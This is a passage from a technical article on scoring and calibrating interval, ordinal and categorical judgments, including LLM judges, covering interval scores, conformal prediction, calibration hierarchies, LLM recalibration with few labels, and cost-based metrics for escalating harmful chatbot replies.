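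The reason is the factor of 2/α, which lets a few large misses dominate the average. Suppose a model answers in millions when the question requires single units. The answer is off by a factor of about a million, so the penalty is 20 × ln(1,000,000) = 276. Averaged over 1,000 questions, this one mistake adds 0.28 to the score. Three such mistakes would add 0.83, more than the whole difference between GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, while lowering coverage by only 0.3 percentage points. The prompt includes an instruction to match the required units, but an evaluator should still read the ten or twenty questions with the largest penalties before drawing conclusions from an average. This helps distinguish confused units from badly mistaken beliefs about the economy, which need different remedies.

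The interval score is proper because it penalizes large misses heavily. If an evaluator capped the penalty, models could improve their expected scores by submitting ranges that are too narrow. To keep a few very large misses from obscuring the other results, it is safer to report the average width, the coverage and the typical size of a miss alongside the score.

Stating a confidence level in the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt asked for a range without one, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.33% to 68.24% and its score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Opus 4.6 changed by similar amounts. Qin and Andriushchenko describe the ranges given without a confidence level as less calibrated, but those ranges can't be overconfident, because the evaluator supplied the 90% level used to score them.

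### Ranges that barely widen

If a model understands confidence levels, its 99% ranges should be considerably wider than its 90% ranges. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using *FermiEval*, a set of estimation questions from American school science competitions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (here 10¹³, recorded as 13), so the scores are on a log scale. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, all of which are small and now old.

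On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the true answer about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, raising the stated confidence hardly helped. The last column shows results after adjusting the ranges by a method explained below.

| Stated confidence | Coverage | Interval score | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 27.9 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 55.6 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 237.6 | 109.0 |

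The interval score worsens from row to row mostly because the penalty for a miss rises. The penalty factor, 2/α, is 20 at 90% confidence, 40 at 95% and 200 at 99%. If a model gave the same narrow ranges at every level and misses made up nearly the whole score, the score would double and then grow fivefold. GPT-4o-mini's score doubled and then grew by a factor of 4.3. Even an ideal forecaster's expected score usually gets worse at higher confidence, so scores at different confidence levels shouldn't be compared.

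At 99%, all three models scored worse than they would have by giving the range 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ for every question. The test set includes only questions with answers in that range, so they would have had no misses and a score equal to the range's width, 200. Instead, they scored 238, 319 and 322.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model bases its range on only a slice of the possibilities it has inferred, as if that slice were the whole. This would explain why coverage stalls at about the same level whatever confidence level the evaluator requests. If the slice also varies randomly between attempts, an evaluator could recover the correct range by asking the same question many times. For a 90% range, the evaluator would take the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds. The stalled coverage fits this theory, but it would also occur if the model had learned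 to write plausible-looking ranges regardless of the requested confidence level.

For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also built ranges from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible exponent before printing an answer. The method collects the most probable exponents until their combined probability passes the target confidence level, then takes the span from the lowest to the highest as the range. At 90% confidence, coverage rose from 63% to 85%, but the interval score got worse, from 27.9 to 33.3. One exponent far from the others can make the range very wide. At 99%, where the penalty for a miss is ten times as large, the method improved the score from 237.6 to 191.0.

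### What conformal widening repairs

An evaluator who has questions with known answers can correct a judge's coverage without understanding its mistakes. The adjustment in the table above is a form of *conformal prediction*. For each of *n* known questions, the evaluator records how far the truth fell outside the range, using a negative number if it fell inside. The evaluator then sorts these numbers from smallest to largest, takes the one at rank (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, and moves both bounds of every new range outward by that amount.

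Suppose a judge has given 80% ranges on nine known questions, and the distances are −6, −4, −3, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. Only four of the nine ranges contained the truth. The rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the eighth distance is 4, so each end of a new range moves out by 4, and 40 to 60 becomes 36 to 64. If the judge had been too cautious, the eighth distance would be negative and the ranges would shrink.

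The adjusted ranges are guaranteed to have at least the stated coverage on average, however bad the judge is, provided that the new questions are *exchangeable* with the known ones. Roughly, this means that shuffling the known and new questions together wouldn't change what anyone should expect. Randomly splitting one question set meets this condition, but it fails if the known questions come from before a financial crisis and the new ones from during it.

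In FermiEval, the adjustment brought coverage close to the stated level for all the models. The abstract reports that the interval score at 99% confidence fell by 54%. That figure matches GPT-4o-mini alone (237.6 to 109.0), whereas the average over the three models fell by 59%. At 90% confidence, the average fell by 25%. Most of the gain at 99% comes from avoiding misses, since a miss adds 200 to the score for each unit of distance between the true value and the range.

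The adjusted ranges had correct coverage but were not informative. When 1% of ranges miss the true value and the penalty is 200 per unit of distance, the average score is the average width plus twice the average distance of the misses. The average score here was 109, in powers of ten, so the average width or the average miss must be at least 36 orders of magnitude.

The adjustment is crude because it adds the same amount to every range. With 500 known questions at 99% confidence, the rank is 496, so the fifth-largest miss sets the amount added. A few bizarre errors then widen the ranges for easy questions that the model had answered well. At 99% confidence, the method also needs at least 99 known questions to produce a finite range. Because it guarantees coverage only on average, coverage can still be too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones.

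### Three stocks on one day

Tests of ranges often rely on samples that are too small. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a model gives an 80% range for a stock's return over the rest of the trading day, using only information available at the time of the forecast. It uses the interval score for the range and a Brier score for the forecast of whether the price will rise. The design is sensible, but so far there is only a pilot, with 33 forecasts by six older models for Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on January 15, 2025.

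In the morning forecasts, each model gave three ranges. The reported coverage is between 0.81 and 0.83, and the interval scores are between 0.042 and 0.046. But the share of three ranges that contain the truth can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the coverage column must contain something other than coverage as Ghosh and Devarakonda use the word in their discussion. Even a correct figure would be weak evidence of calibration, because all three of a perfectly calibrated judge's 80% ranges would contain the truth about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Ghosh and Devarakonda call the results a check of their software and not statistically conclusive, and the results are not a sound basis for ranking the models.

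### Ranges made of neighboring categories

A judge can also give a range on an ordinal scale, such as "grade 2 or 3". The result is a *prediction set*. An evaluator can measure its coverage, its size (the number of categories it contains) and whether it has gaps. The set "child or senior" for a person's age group has a gap because it leaves out the teenagers and adults in between.

When there are few categories, equally correct ranges can have different coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. At 80% confidence, 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 are all correct equal-tailed ranges. They all have an expected interval score of 3, but their coverage runs from 80% to 100%. On an ordinal scale, coverage above the stated level is therefore not always a sign of excessive caution.

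A set of categories can have gaps when a method picks them by probability alone. Suppose a judge gives five grades probabilities of 0.09, 0.12, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.35. The two most likely grades are the third and the fifth, so a set of two would skip the fourth. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by choosing categories with the ranked probability score (RPS). For each new item, the method calculates the RPS that the judge's forecast would get if each category in turn were the truth, and keeps every category whose score is below a threshold. It sets the threshold using items with known labels, as in conformal widening.

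Judge A from the opening section gave probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05 to retinal grades 0 to 4. Its RPS would be 1.635 if the grade were 0, then 0.735, 0.135, 0.535 and 1.435 for grades 1 to 4. With a threshold of 0.6, the set contains grades 2 and 3, and with a threshold of 0.8 it contains grades 1 to 3. The scores always fall until the median grade and rise after it, so the set can't have a gap.

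Haas and colleagues compared several methods on images of breast tissue in four categories, from normal to invasive cancer. These are the results for three of the methods at 95% confidence.

| Method | Coverage | Average size | Gaps (0 = none, 1 = most possible) | Average miss, in steps | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable categories | 95.5% | 1.77 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Shortest set of neighbors | 95.2% | 1.98 | 0 | 1.87 | 4.39 |
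| RPS | 95.1% | 2.86 | 0 | 1.06 | 4.05 |

The methods have nearly the same coverage, but their sets differ a lot in size. The first method's sets are the smallest partly because they leave out categories in the middle. The RPS sets are larger than the shortest sets of neighbors, but when they miss, they are usually only one step off. Haas and colleagues conclude that the RPS balances width and the size of misses well. The evidence for that is weak on these images, because the difference between 4.39 and 4.05 is much smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, and the two methods are nearly tied at 90% confidence (3.32 and 3.34).

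Neither method beats listing all four categories every time, which gives a set that is three steps wide and never misses, so its interval score is 3. On a dataset of retinal images with five grades, listing every grade would score 4, while the best method at 95% confidence scored 4.98. Listing every category also beats every method that Haas and colleagues scored on these two image datasets at 90%, 95% and 98% confidence. But on photographs of faces in six age groups, the RPS sets scored 3.75 at 95% confidence, clearly better than the 5 for listing all the groups.

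At 95% confidence, a one-step miss is penalized as much as 40 steps of width, on scales only three or four steps long. Even so, equal-tailed sets based on correct probabilities for each image would score at least as well on average as listing the full scale. The sets tested here did worse, so the models behind them must misjudge which images are uncertain. Their 95% coverage does not reveal this fault, but an evaluator can detect it by including the full scale as a baseline in every comparison of prediction sets.

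## Calibration when the categories have an order

Coverage tests a single stated probability, such as 95% for a range. A judge that gives a probability for every grade states several, and some can match the outcomes while others are badly wrong. Whether the judge counts as calibrated therefore depends on which probabilities the evaluator checks.

### Expected calibration error

According to Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, the most common check covers only the category that a model rates most likely. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). For each item, the evaluator notes the judge's most likely category, its stated probability, and whether it matched the reference. The evaluator then sorts the items into bins by stated probability and calculates

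ECE = Σ (bin's share of all items) × |share correct in the bin − average stated probability in the bin|

Suppose a judge states about 90% confidence on 60 items and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It states about 60% confidence on 40 others and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives an example of how much ECE can miss when it checks only the most likely category. A judge gives every item a 40% chance of being low, 30% medium and 30% high, but 40% of the items are low, 50% are medium and 10% are high. The judge's most likely category is always low, which is right 40% of the time, so the ECE is zero. Yet the judge's probability for "high" is three times the actual rate. If "high" meant severe harm, a team that relied on these probabilities would prepare for 30 severe cases in every 100 items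 when there were only 10.

The ECE would also be zero if 10% of the items were medium and 50% were high, even though the judge would then be understating severe harm instead of overstating it.

### Six meanings of "calibrated"

Statisticians have defined many stricter forms of calibration. Six forms matter most for ordered categories, counting the one that the ECE measures.

| Type of calibration | What has to be true |
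|---|---|
| Confidence (measured by the ECE) | When the most likely category has a stated probability of *p*, it occurs a share *p* of the time |
| Marginal | Over all items, each category's average stated probability equals its share of the outcomes |
| Class-wise | Among items with a stated probability *p* for category *k*, a share *p* are in category *k* |
| Threshold | Among items with a stated probability *p* for "category *k* or lower", a share *p* are in category *k* or lower |
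| Probabilistic | PIT values, explained below, spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
| Auto-calibration | Among items with the same full set of probabilities, every category occurs as often as stated |

The *probability integral transform* (PIT) turns each outcome into a number that shows where the outcome fell within the judge's forecast. Let *F*(*k*) be the stated probability of category *k* or lower. If the outcome is category *y*, the PIT value is a random number between *F*(*y* − 1) and *F*(*y*). Judge A from the opening section gave retinal grades 0 to 4 probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05, so the PIT value for an outcome of grade 2 is a random number between 0.20 and 0.70.

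If the judge's probabilities are right, a histogram of its PIT values is flat. Peaks at both ends mean extreme outcomes are more common than the judge stated, and a peak in the middle means they are less common. A slope means the judge's forecasts tend to be too high or too low. For continuous quantities, a flat histogram also means that ranges between two of the judge's quantiles contain the outcome as often as the judge's probabilities imply.

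Resin and colleagues show that auto-calibration implies the other five kinds of calibration. Class-wise calibration and threshold calibration each imply marginal calibration, because probabilities that are right within every group of items are also right on average. No other implication holds among the six. In particular, a judge can have threshold calibration without class-wise or probabilistic calibration, and can have either of those without threshold calibration.

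When there are only two categories, class-wise, threshold, probabilistic and auto-calibration are all the same thing, which makes yes-or-no judgments much easier to check.

Threshold and probabilistic calibration use the order of the categories but not the numbers assigned to them. Renumbering the top category from 3 to 4 raised quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) in an earlier example, but it would leave both kinds of calibration unchanged. Marginal and class-wise calibration use neither the order nor the numbers.

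Auto-calibration would be the best property to test, but testing it is rarely practical. If a judge spreads its probability over five grades in steps of 10 percentage points, it can make 1,001 different forecasts. A test set of 1,000 items then averages less than one item per possible forecast, far too few to compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

### One reliability diagram per threshold

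Threshold calibration is easier to test. The evaluator picks a cut-off and, for each item, adds up the judge's probabilities for the categories at or below it and notes whether the reference label is also at or below it. The evaluator then groups items with similar totals into bins and plots each bin as a point on a *reliability diagram*. The horizontal axis shows the bin's average total, and the vertical axis shows the share of its items whose reference label was at or below the cut-off. If the judge is calibrated at that cut-off, the points lie on the diagonal.

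For example, suppose a judge gives 50 retinal images about an 80% chance of being grade 1 or lower, and 30 of them are. Their point is at 0.80 on the horizontal axis and 0.60 on the vertical axis, below the diagonal, so the judge tends to grade these images too low. A scale with five grades needs four diagrams, because every image is at or below the top grade.

Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, recommend this set of diagrams for ordinal outcomes. They compared two models of an outcome with five ordered values. A bar chart of predicted and observed totals for each value, which checks marginal calibration, showed nothing wrong with either model. The threshold diagrams showed an S-shaped curve for the model whose probabilities were too cautious because of a programming error.

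### Errors that cancel

A judge can make a large error even when all its threshold diagrams are perfect. In another example from Resin and colleagues, a judge uses only three forecasts, each giving 50% to one category and 25% to each of the other two. The table converts the example's probabilities into counts for 100 items. These counts are best read as exact long-run shares.

| Forecast (low, medium, high) | Items | Actually low | Actually medium | Actually high |
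|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans low: 50%, 25%, 25% | 60 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Leans medium: 25%, 50%, 25% | 20 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Leans high: 25%, 25%, 50% | 20 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The two threshold diagrams have two points each.

| Cut-off | Stated probability | Items | At or below the cut-off | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 40 | 2 + 8 = 10 | 25% |
| Low | 50% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Medium or lower | 50% | 20 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 50% |
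| Medium or lower | 75% | 80 | 54 + 6 = 60 | 75% |

All four points are exactly on the diagonal. Yet when the judge leans medium, it gives the highest category a 25% chance, and that category occurs on 14 of the 20 items (70%).

The diagram doesn't show the error because it pools every item with the same stated probability at the cut-off. The judge gives a 75% chance of "medium or lower" both when it leans low and when it leans medium. Of the 60 items where it leans low, 54 are actually medium or lower, which is 9 more than the 45 expected at 75%. Of the 20 where it leans medium, 6 are medium or lower, which is 9 fewer than the 15 expected. Pooled together, 60 of the 80 items are medium or lower, which matches the stated 75%.

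Other checks do detect a problem here, but none of them points to the highest category. The judge's most likely category is right on 30 + 4 + 10 = 44 items instead of the 50 its probabilities imply, so the ECE is 0.06. The class-wise diagram for "high" shows perfect calibration, but the one for "medium" shows that items given a 50% probability of being "medium" were "medium" only 20% of the time. The four quarters of the PIT histogram contain 25, 19, 31 and 25 items instead of 25 each.

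Running several checks is therefore safer than running one, but no combination of them guarantees calibration. The next table adds two examples that Resin and colleagues discuss. One uses the same three forecasts equally often, with different outcomes, and the other has six forecasts.

| Example | ECE is zero | Marginal | Class-wise | Threshold | PIT | Auto-calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
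| Always 40%, 30%, 30% | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Three forecasts, as above | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Three forecasts, other outcomes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Six forecasts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the ECE column, two tied categories count as one answer, with their probabilities added. The judge with six forecasts passes every check except auto-calibration. It fails that check because when it gives probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, the actual frequencies are 20%, 20% and 60%.

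A PIT histogram can mislead in the same way. For the three forecasts, Resin and colleagues construct outcomes that make the histogram perfectly flat, even though the highest category never occurs when the judge leans low and gives that category a 25% chance.

Splitting the items further before averaging solves this problem. Lane describes a *grouping diagram*, which divides each bin into two groups of items, chosen so that the judge's accuracy differs between them as much as possible. A simpler method is to draw separate threshold diagrams for items where the judge's most likely category is low, medium or high. In the 100-item example, this separates the three forecasts and reveals the error. However, each point is then based on fewer items.

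### Bins, noise and small samples

The choice of bins can also create or hide miscalibration. Suppose a judge states 90% confidence on half the items and 50% on the other half, but is right on 70% of each half. With a separate bin for each half, both bins are off by 20 points and the ECE is 0.20. With a single bin, the judge's average stated confidence is 70%, which matches its accuracy, so the ECE is zero.

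Narrow bins have the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated judge states probabilities close to 50%, luck alone produces an average gap in each bin of about

- 0.12 with 10 items in the bin
- 0.04 with 100 items
- 0.01 with 1,000 items

The ECE adds up the absolute sizes of these gaps, so they don't cancel. With 100 such items split into ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated judge has an expected ECE of about 0.12. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, call this a "noise floor". They prove that more data won't remove it if the bins keep narrowing and the number of items in each stays limited. (Their version of the ECE weights bins by width instead of by number of items, but the noise has the same source.) Comparing the ECEs of two judges is therefore unfair if one was tested on fewer items or with different bins.

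The problem is worse on ordinal scales, because each cut-off needs its own diagram and some cut-offs have few items on one side. If 2% of 200 images are grade 4, the diagram for "grade 3 or lower" has only four images above the cut-off.

One of two good ways to avoid choosing bins is the *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm, which Säilynoja and colleagues use. It sorts the items by stated probability and assumes that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. If the outcomes of five sorted items are no, yes, no, yes and yes, the outcome falls from yes to no between the second and third items. The algorithm therefore averages those two, and the estimated frequencies are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Säilynoja and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated model's curve could stray by chance.

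Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prefer a running total, which doesn't require choosing bins. The evaluator sorts the items by stated probability, counts each outcome as 1 or 0, and adds up outcome minus stated probability, divided by the number of items. The error is the total's largest distance from zero. For the judge that is right 70% of the time whatever probability it states, the total rises to 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 over the items where it stated 50%, then falls back to zero, so the error is 0.10. For a perfectly calibrated judge that states probabilities near 50%, the error averages about 0.06 with 100 items and 0.006 with 10,000.

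Neither method would find the error in the 100-item example. The surplus and the shortfall have the same stated probability, 75%, so both methods mix them together.

### Calibration without information

A judge that always predicts the base rates, like the model in Galdran's example that returned 0.6 for every patient, can pass all of these checks. The 100-item example has 40 low, 30 medium and 30 high items, so a judge that gave every item probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% would even be auto-calibrated.

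Proper scoring rules penalize this kind of forecast, and splitting the score shows why. Lane gives the standard formula:

score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

*Resolution* measures how much the outcomes differ between groups of items with different forecasts. *Uncertainty* depends only on the outcomes, and equals the score from always stating the base rates. For the ranked probability score (RPS), an evaluator calculates each part at every threshold and adds up the results:

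- calibration error is the average of (stated probability − observed share in the group)²
- resolution is the average of (observed share in the group − overall share)²
- uncertainty is overall share × (1 − overall share)

In the 100-item example, 40% of items are low and 70% are medium or lower, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45.

| Judge | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | RPS |
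|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the base rates | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.450 |
| Three forecasts, grouped by full forecast | 0.063 | 0.088 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| Three forecasts, grouped by probability at each threshold | 0 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.425 |

The judge with three forecasts has the better score because its forecasts carry some information, and that outweighs its calibration error. If the evaluator replaced each of the judge's forecasts with the category shares observed when the judge gave that forecast, the calibration error would fall to zero and the RPS to 0.45 − 0.088 = 0.362.

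The last two rows describe the same judge and the same outcomes. Grouping the items by their full forecasts gives a calibration error of 0.063, while grouping them as in the threshold diagrams gives zero. Resolution changes by the same amount, so the total score stays the same. A reported calibration error therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how they grouped the items.

Lane also points out that software often gives every item a slightly different forecast, so each item would form its own group. Resolution then equals uncertainty, and the calibration error equals the whole score. An evaluator has to merge similar forecasts before the split is informative, which brings back the problem of choosing bins.

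### Clinical risk models

Errors that cancel each other out also occur in ordinary statistical models. In *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, Edlinger, Van Smeden and colleagues (2021) simulated 200,000 patients with three ordered outcomes and known true risks, then fitted several regression models. They measured calibration with a *slope*, which is 1 when the stated probabilities are as spread out as they should be. A slope below 1 means high probabilities are too high and low ones too low.

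The standard model for ordered outcomes assumes *proportional odds*, meaning that a risk factor such as age multiplies the odds by the same amount at every cut-off. In one simulation where this assumption was slightly wrong, the model's slope was 1.02 at both cut-offs but only 0.75 for the middle category. An evaluator who drew only threshold diagrams would have seen almost no sign of the problem. The model's estimates of a patient's risks were typically off by only about one percentage point in that case, but the error was larger in a simulation that departed further from proportional odds.

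| Model | Slopes at the two cut-offs | Slope, middle category | Typical error in a patient's risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial (ignores order) | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| Stereotype (a compromise) | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| Proportional odds | 1.21, 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.075 |

The stereotype model has perfect slopes by category and by cut-off, yet its risk estimates for individual patients are typically off by about six percentage points. The proportional-odds model, whose slopes are visibly wrong, is only slightly worse. The multinomial model was bound to do well here because the researchers generated the data from a model of the same form. When they generated data with proportional odds instead, the multinomial model had a poor slope for the middle category (1.38 in one simulation), although its errors were modest.

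The ranking changed when Edlinger and colleagues fitted the models to only 100 patients from the simulation with the slight violation. The multinomial model then had the largest errors, and its slope for the middle category was 0.31, against 0.55 for proportional odds. The multinomial model has more parameters to estimate, so it fits more of the noise.

The researchers also fitted six models to data on 4,888 real patients in Innsbruck with suspected coronary artery disease, to predict which of five grades of severity each patient had. The models were almost equally good at telling the grades apart, scoring 0.693 or 0.694 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they gave the same patients very different probabilities, especially for the second-mildest grade, and a measure of ranking alone would not have shown this.

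### Correcting a language model with 20 labels

Kim, Chung and Jang (2024) proposed a training loss that accounts for the order of the categories, to help a classifier learn calibrated probabilities as it trains. Most people who use an LLM as a judge can't retrain it. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) instead corrects the probabilities of an already trained model using a few labeled examples.

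They tested four small open LLMs on Amazon reviews from three product categories, rated 1 to 5 stars, and on transcribed video clips, rated on seven levels of sentiment. The models were badly overconfident. On average, they gave their most likely category a probability of 92% to 96%. The main model, with 7 billion parameters, was right on 66% to 75% of the reviews and 32% of the clips. On the clips, that implies an ECE of about 0.6.

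The model's star ratings also tended to be lower than the reviewers'. A simple correction would mix the model's probabilities with the base rates, giving the model less weight the less reliable it is. Wang and colleagues show that this can't fix errors that tend in one direction. If the model is certain of 4 stars and the truth is 5, the mixture gives 5 stars no more probability than the base rates alone would.

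CORDIAL can move probability to a neighboring category. Let *q*(*y*) be the model's probability for category *y* and π(*z*) the base rate of category *z*. The corrected probability is

*P*(*z*) = ρ Σ *q*(*y*) *G*(*z*) + (1 − ρ) π(*z*)

where the sum runs over *y*, and *G* is a bell curve over the categories, centered at *s* × *y* + *d*. The method estimates five numbers from the labeled examples:

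- *d* shifts every answer up or down
- *s* stretches or shrinks the scale
- κ sets how narrow the bell curve is
- ρ sets how much weight the model gets against the base rates
- a "temperature" softens the model's overconfident probabilities before the other steps

If the model assigns 100% probability to 4 stars, and the estimates are *d* = 0.5, *s* = 1, κ = 1 and ρ = 1, the bell curve is centered at 4.5 stars. The corrected probabilities are then about 47% for 5 stars, 47% for 4 and 6% for 3.

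With so few labels, many values of the five numbers fit almost equally well, so the method averages over them. It then combines the result with three simpler corrections. The table shows the log score (lower is better) for the 7-billion-parameter model on music reviews and on the video clips.

| Correction | Music, 20 labels | Music, 200 labels | Clips, 20 labels | Clips, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
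| None | 1.34 | 1.34 | 5.81 | 5.81 |
| Temperature only | 0.69 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.98 | 0.45 | 2.02 | 1.22 |
| Three simpler corrections combined | 0.52 | 0.43 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| CORDIAL | 0.47 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

For comparison, giving all seven sentiment levels the same probability would score ln(7) = 1.95. The uncorrected model scores far worse than that on the clips, even though its most likely category is right more than twice as often as a random guess. Most of the improvement comes from correcting the overconfidence at all, since the three simpler methods together achieve nearly as much as CORDIAL.

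CORDIAL's lead is small but consistent. Across the four models and four data sets, it had the best log score in 76 of 80 comparisons with 5 to 100 labels. With 20 labels, it also beat the combination of simpler methods on the RPS, by 0.008 to 0.017. The two methods had about the same accuracy, so CORDIAL improved the probabilities rather than the choice of category.

A better log score or RPS can come from better resolution or better calibration. Wang and colleagues therefore also grouped the items by the model's most likely category and compared the corrected probabilities with the actual labels in each group. CORDIAL's probabilities were closest to the labels on all four data sets. This is direct evidence of better calibration, but the comparison averages over each group, so opposite errors within a group could cancel.

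Dirichlet calibration allows almost any pattern of correction, but it requires estimating 30 numbers for five categories and 56 for seven. Estimating *m* numbers from *n* labels worsens the log score by roughly *m*/(2*n*). With 20 labels and five categories, the score worsens by about 30/40 = 0.75 for Dirichlet calibration and 5/40 = 0.125 for CORDIAL, which estimates five numbers. With 1,000 labels, it worsens by only 0.015 and 0.0025, and Dirichlet calibration can do better overall by correcting errors that a shift and a stretch can't. It became clearly better at 500 to 2,000 labels, depending on the data set.

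With 20 labels, Dirichlet calibration also reversed the order of at least one pair of neighboring categories in 45% to 70% of attempts, so that a higher answer from the model led to a clearly lower prediction. CORDIAL did this in at most 10% of attempts.

An evaluator with only a few labels could put them in the prompt as examples. When Wang and colleagues did this with 20 to 100 labels, accuracy was between 6 points lower and 2 points higher than with CORDIAL, but the log score was 2.3 to 3.3 times as large. The examples helped the model choose a category about as well as CORDIAL did, but left its probabilities much less trustworthy.

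## Matching the metric to the decision

Poor calibration matters more or less depending on how people use the probabilities. It matters to a team that escalates anything with a 10% chance of severe harm, but not to one that reads only the most likely category. An evaluator can therefore start with the action a judgment triggers and look for a metric that penalizes errors that lead to the wrong action.

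### Same kappas, different costs

Suppose people have rated ten chatbot replies for harm from 1 to 5, and a company escalates every reply rated 4 or 5 to a safety team. Two more made-up judges rate the same replies.

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

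Each judge makes four one-step errors, so exact agreement is 60% for both. Both use every category twice, so the penalties expected by chance are the same as for judges A and B. Both judges have a kappa of 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 without weights, 1 − 4/16 = 0.75 with linear weights and 1 − 4/40 = 0.9 with quadratic weights.

Judge C errs only on the milder replies, so it escalates exactly the four serious ones. Judge D escalates only two of those four and also sends the safety team two replies that people rated 3.

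*Expected cost* separates the two judges. The evaluator sets a cost *cᵢⱼ* for taking action *j* when the true category is *i*, and averages the costs over all items. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, writes this as

expected cost = Σ *cᵢⱼ* × *Pᵢ* × *Rᵢⱼ*

where *Pᵢ* is the share of items in category *i* and *Rᵢⱼ* is the share of those items on which the judge's answer leads to action *j*. The actions don't have to match the categories. Here there are five categories and two actions, and the company might set these costs:

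| Human rating | Escalate | Don't escalate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 10 |

Judge C has a cost of 0, and judge D has a cost of (2 × 10 + 2 × 1)/10 = 2.2 per reply. Escalating everything would cost 6 × 1/10 = 0.6, and escalating nothing would cost 4 × 10/10 = 4. Ferrer recommends dividing a system's cost by that of the lowest-cost fixed action, which gives 2.2/0.6 = 3.7 for D. If the result is above 1, the company would do better to ignore the judge. D has a QWK of 0.9, but it is useful only if a missed serious reply costs between one and two times as much as a needless escalation.

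The formula also lets an evaluator replace the test set's mix of items with the mix expected in use. If only 5% of real replies are serious and D's error rates stay the same, D's average loss is 10 × 0.05 × 1/2 + 1 × 0.95 × 1/3 = 0.57 per reply. The average loss from escalating nothing is 0.50, so D is still worse than a fixed action.

If a judge gives probabilities, the costs also determine when to escalate. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 to grades 1 to 5. The most likely grade is 3, which wouldn't trigger an escalation. But the chance of a 4 or 5 is 0.20, so the expected cost is 10 × 0.20 = 2 for leaving the reply alone and 1 × 0.80 = 0.8 for escalating it. At these costs, the company should escalate whenever the chance of a serious reply exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

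In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found a fault like D's in real judges. They compared small LLM judges with GPT-5 on the severity of safety failures in Norwegian-language conversations. Of the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high, the smallest judge rated 44% low or a pass. Two larger judges did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 itself did so 4% of the time when it rated the cases again. A judge can make this error and still rank the tested models correctly, so they rejected rank correlation as the test of a judge. Their reference ratings also came from an LLM, so some of the 44% may be GPT-5's mistakes.

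### When quadratic weights can stand in for cost

The numerator in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is an expected cost with *cᵢⱼ* = (*i* − *j*)². This is a fair approximation when the action varies smoothly with the rating. If the safety team spends time on each reply in proportion to its severity, an error in either direction wastes a little time when it is one step and a lot when it is four. It is a poor approximation when the action changes abruptly at a cut-off.

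Comparing judges by QWK also requires their ratings to be about equally spread out, because a wider spread can raise QWK even when the squared errors are larger. An evaluator who wants to penalize errors by their squared distance can avoid this problem by reporting the mean squared error.

When costs are symmetric, average cost and QWK may rank methods in nearly the same way. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) uses a cost matrix fixed in advance as its main metric. With one network and a symmetric matrix, the three training methods it compares have average costs of 1.081, 1.095 and 1.219, and QWKs of 0.803, 0.804 and 0.766. The first two methods swap ranks between the measures, but the differences between them are too small to matter.

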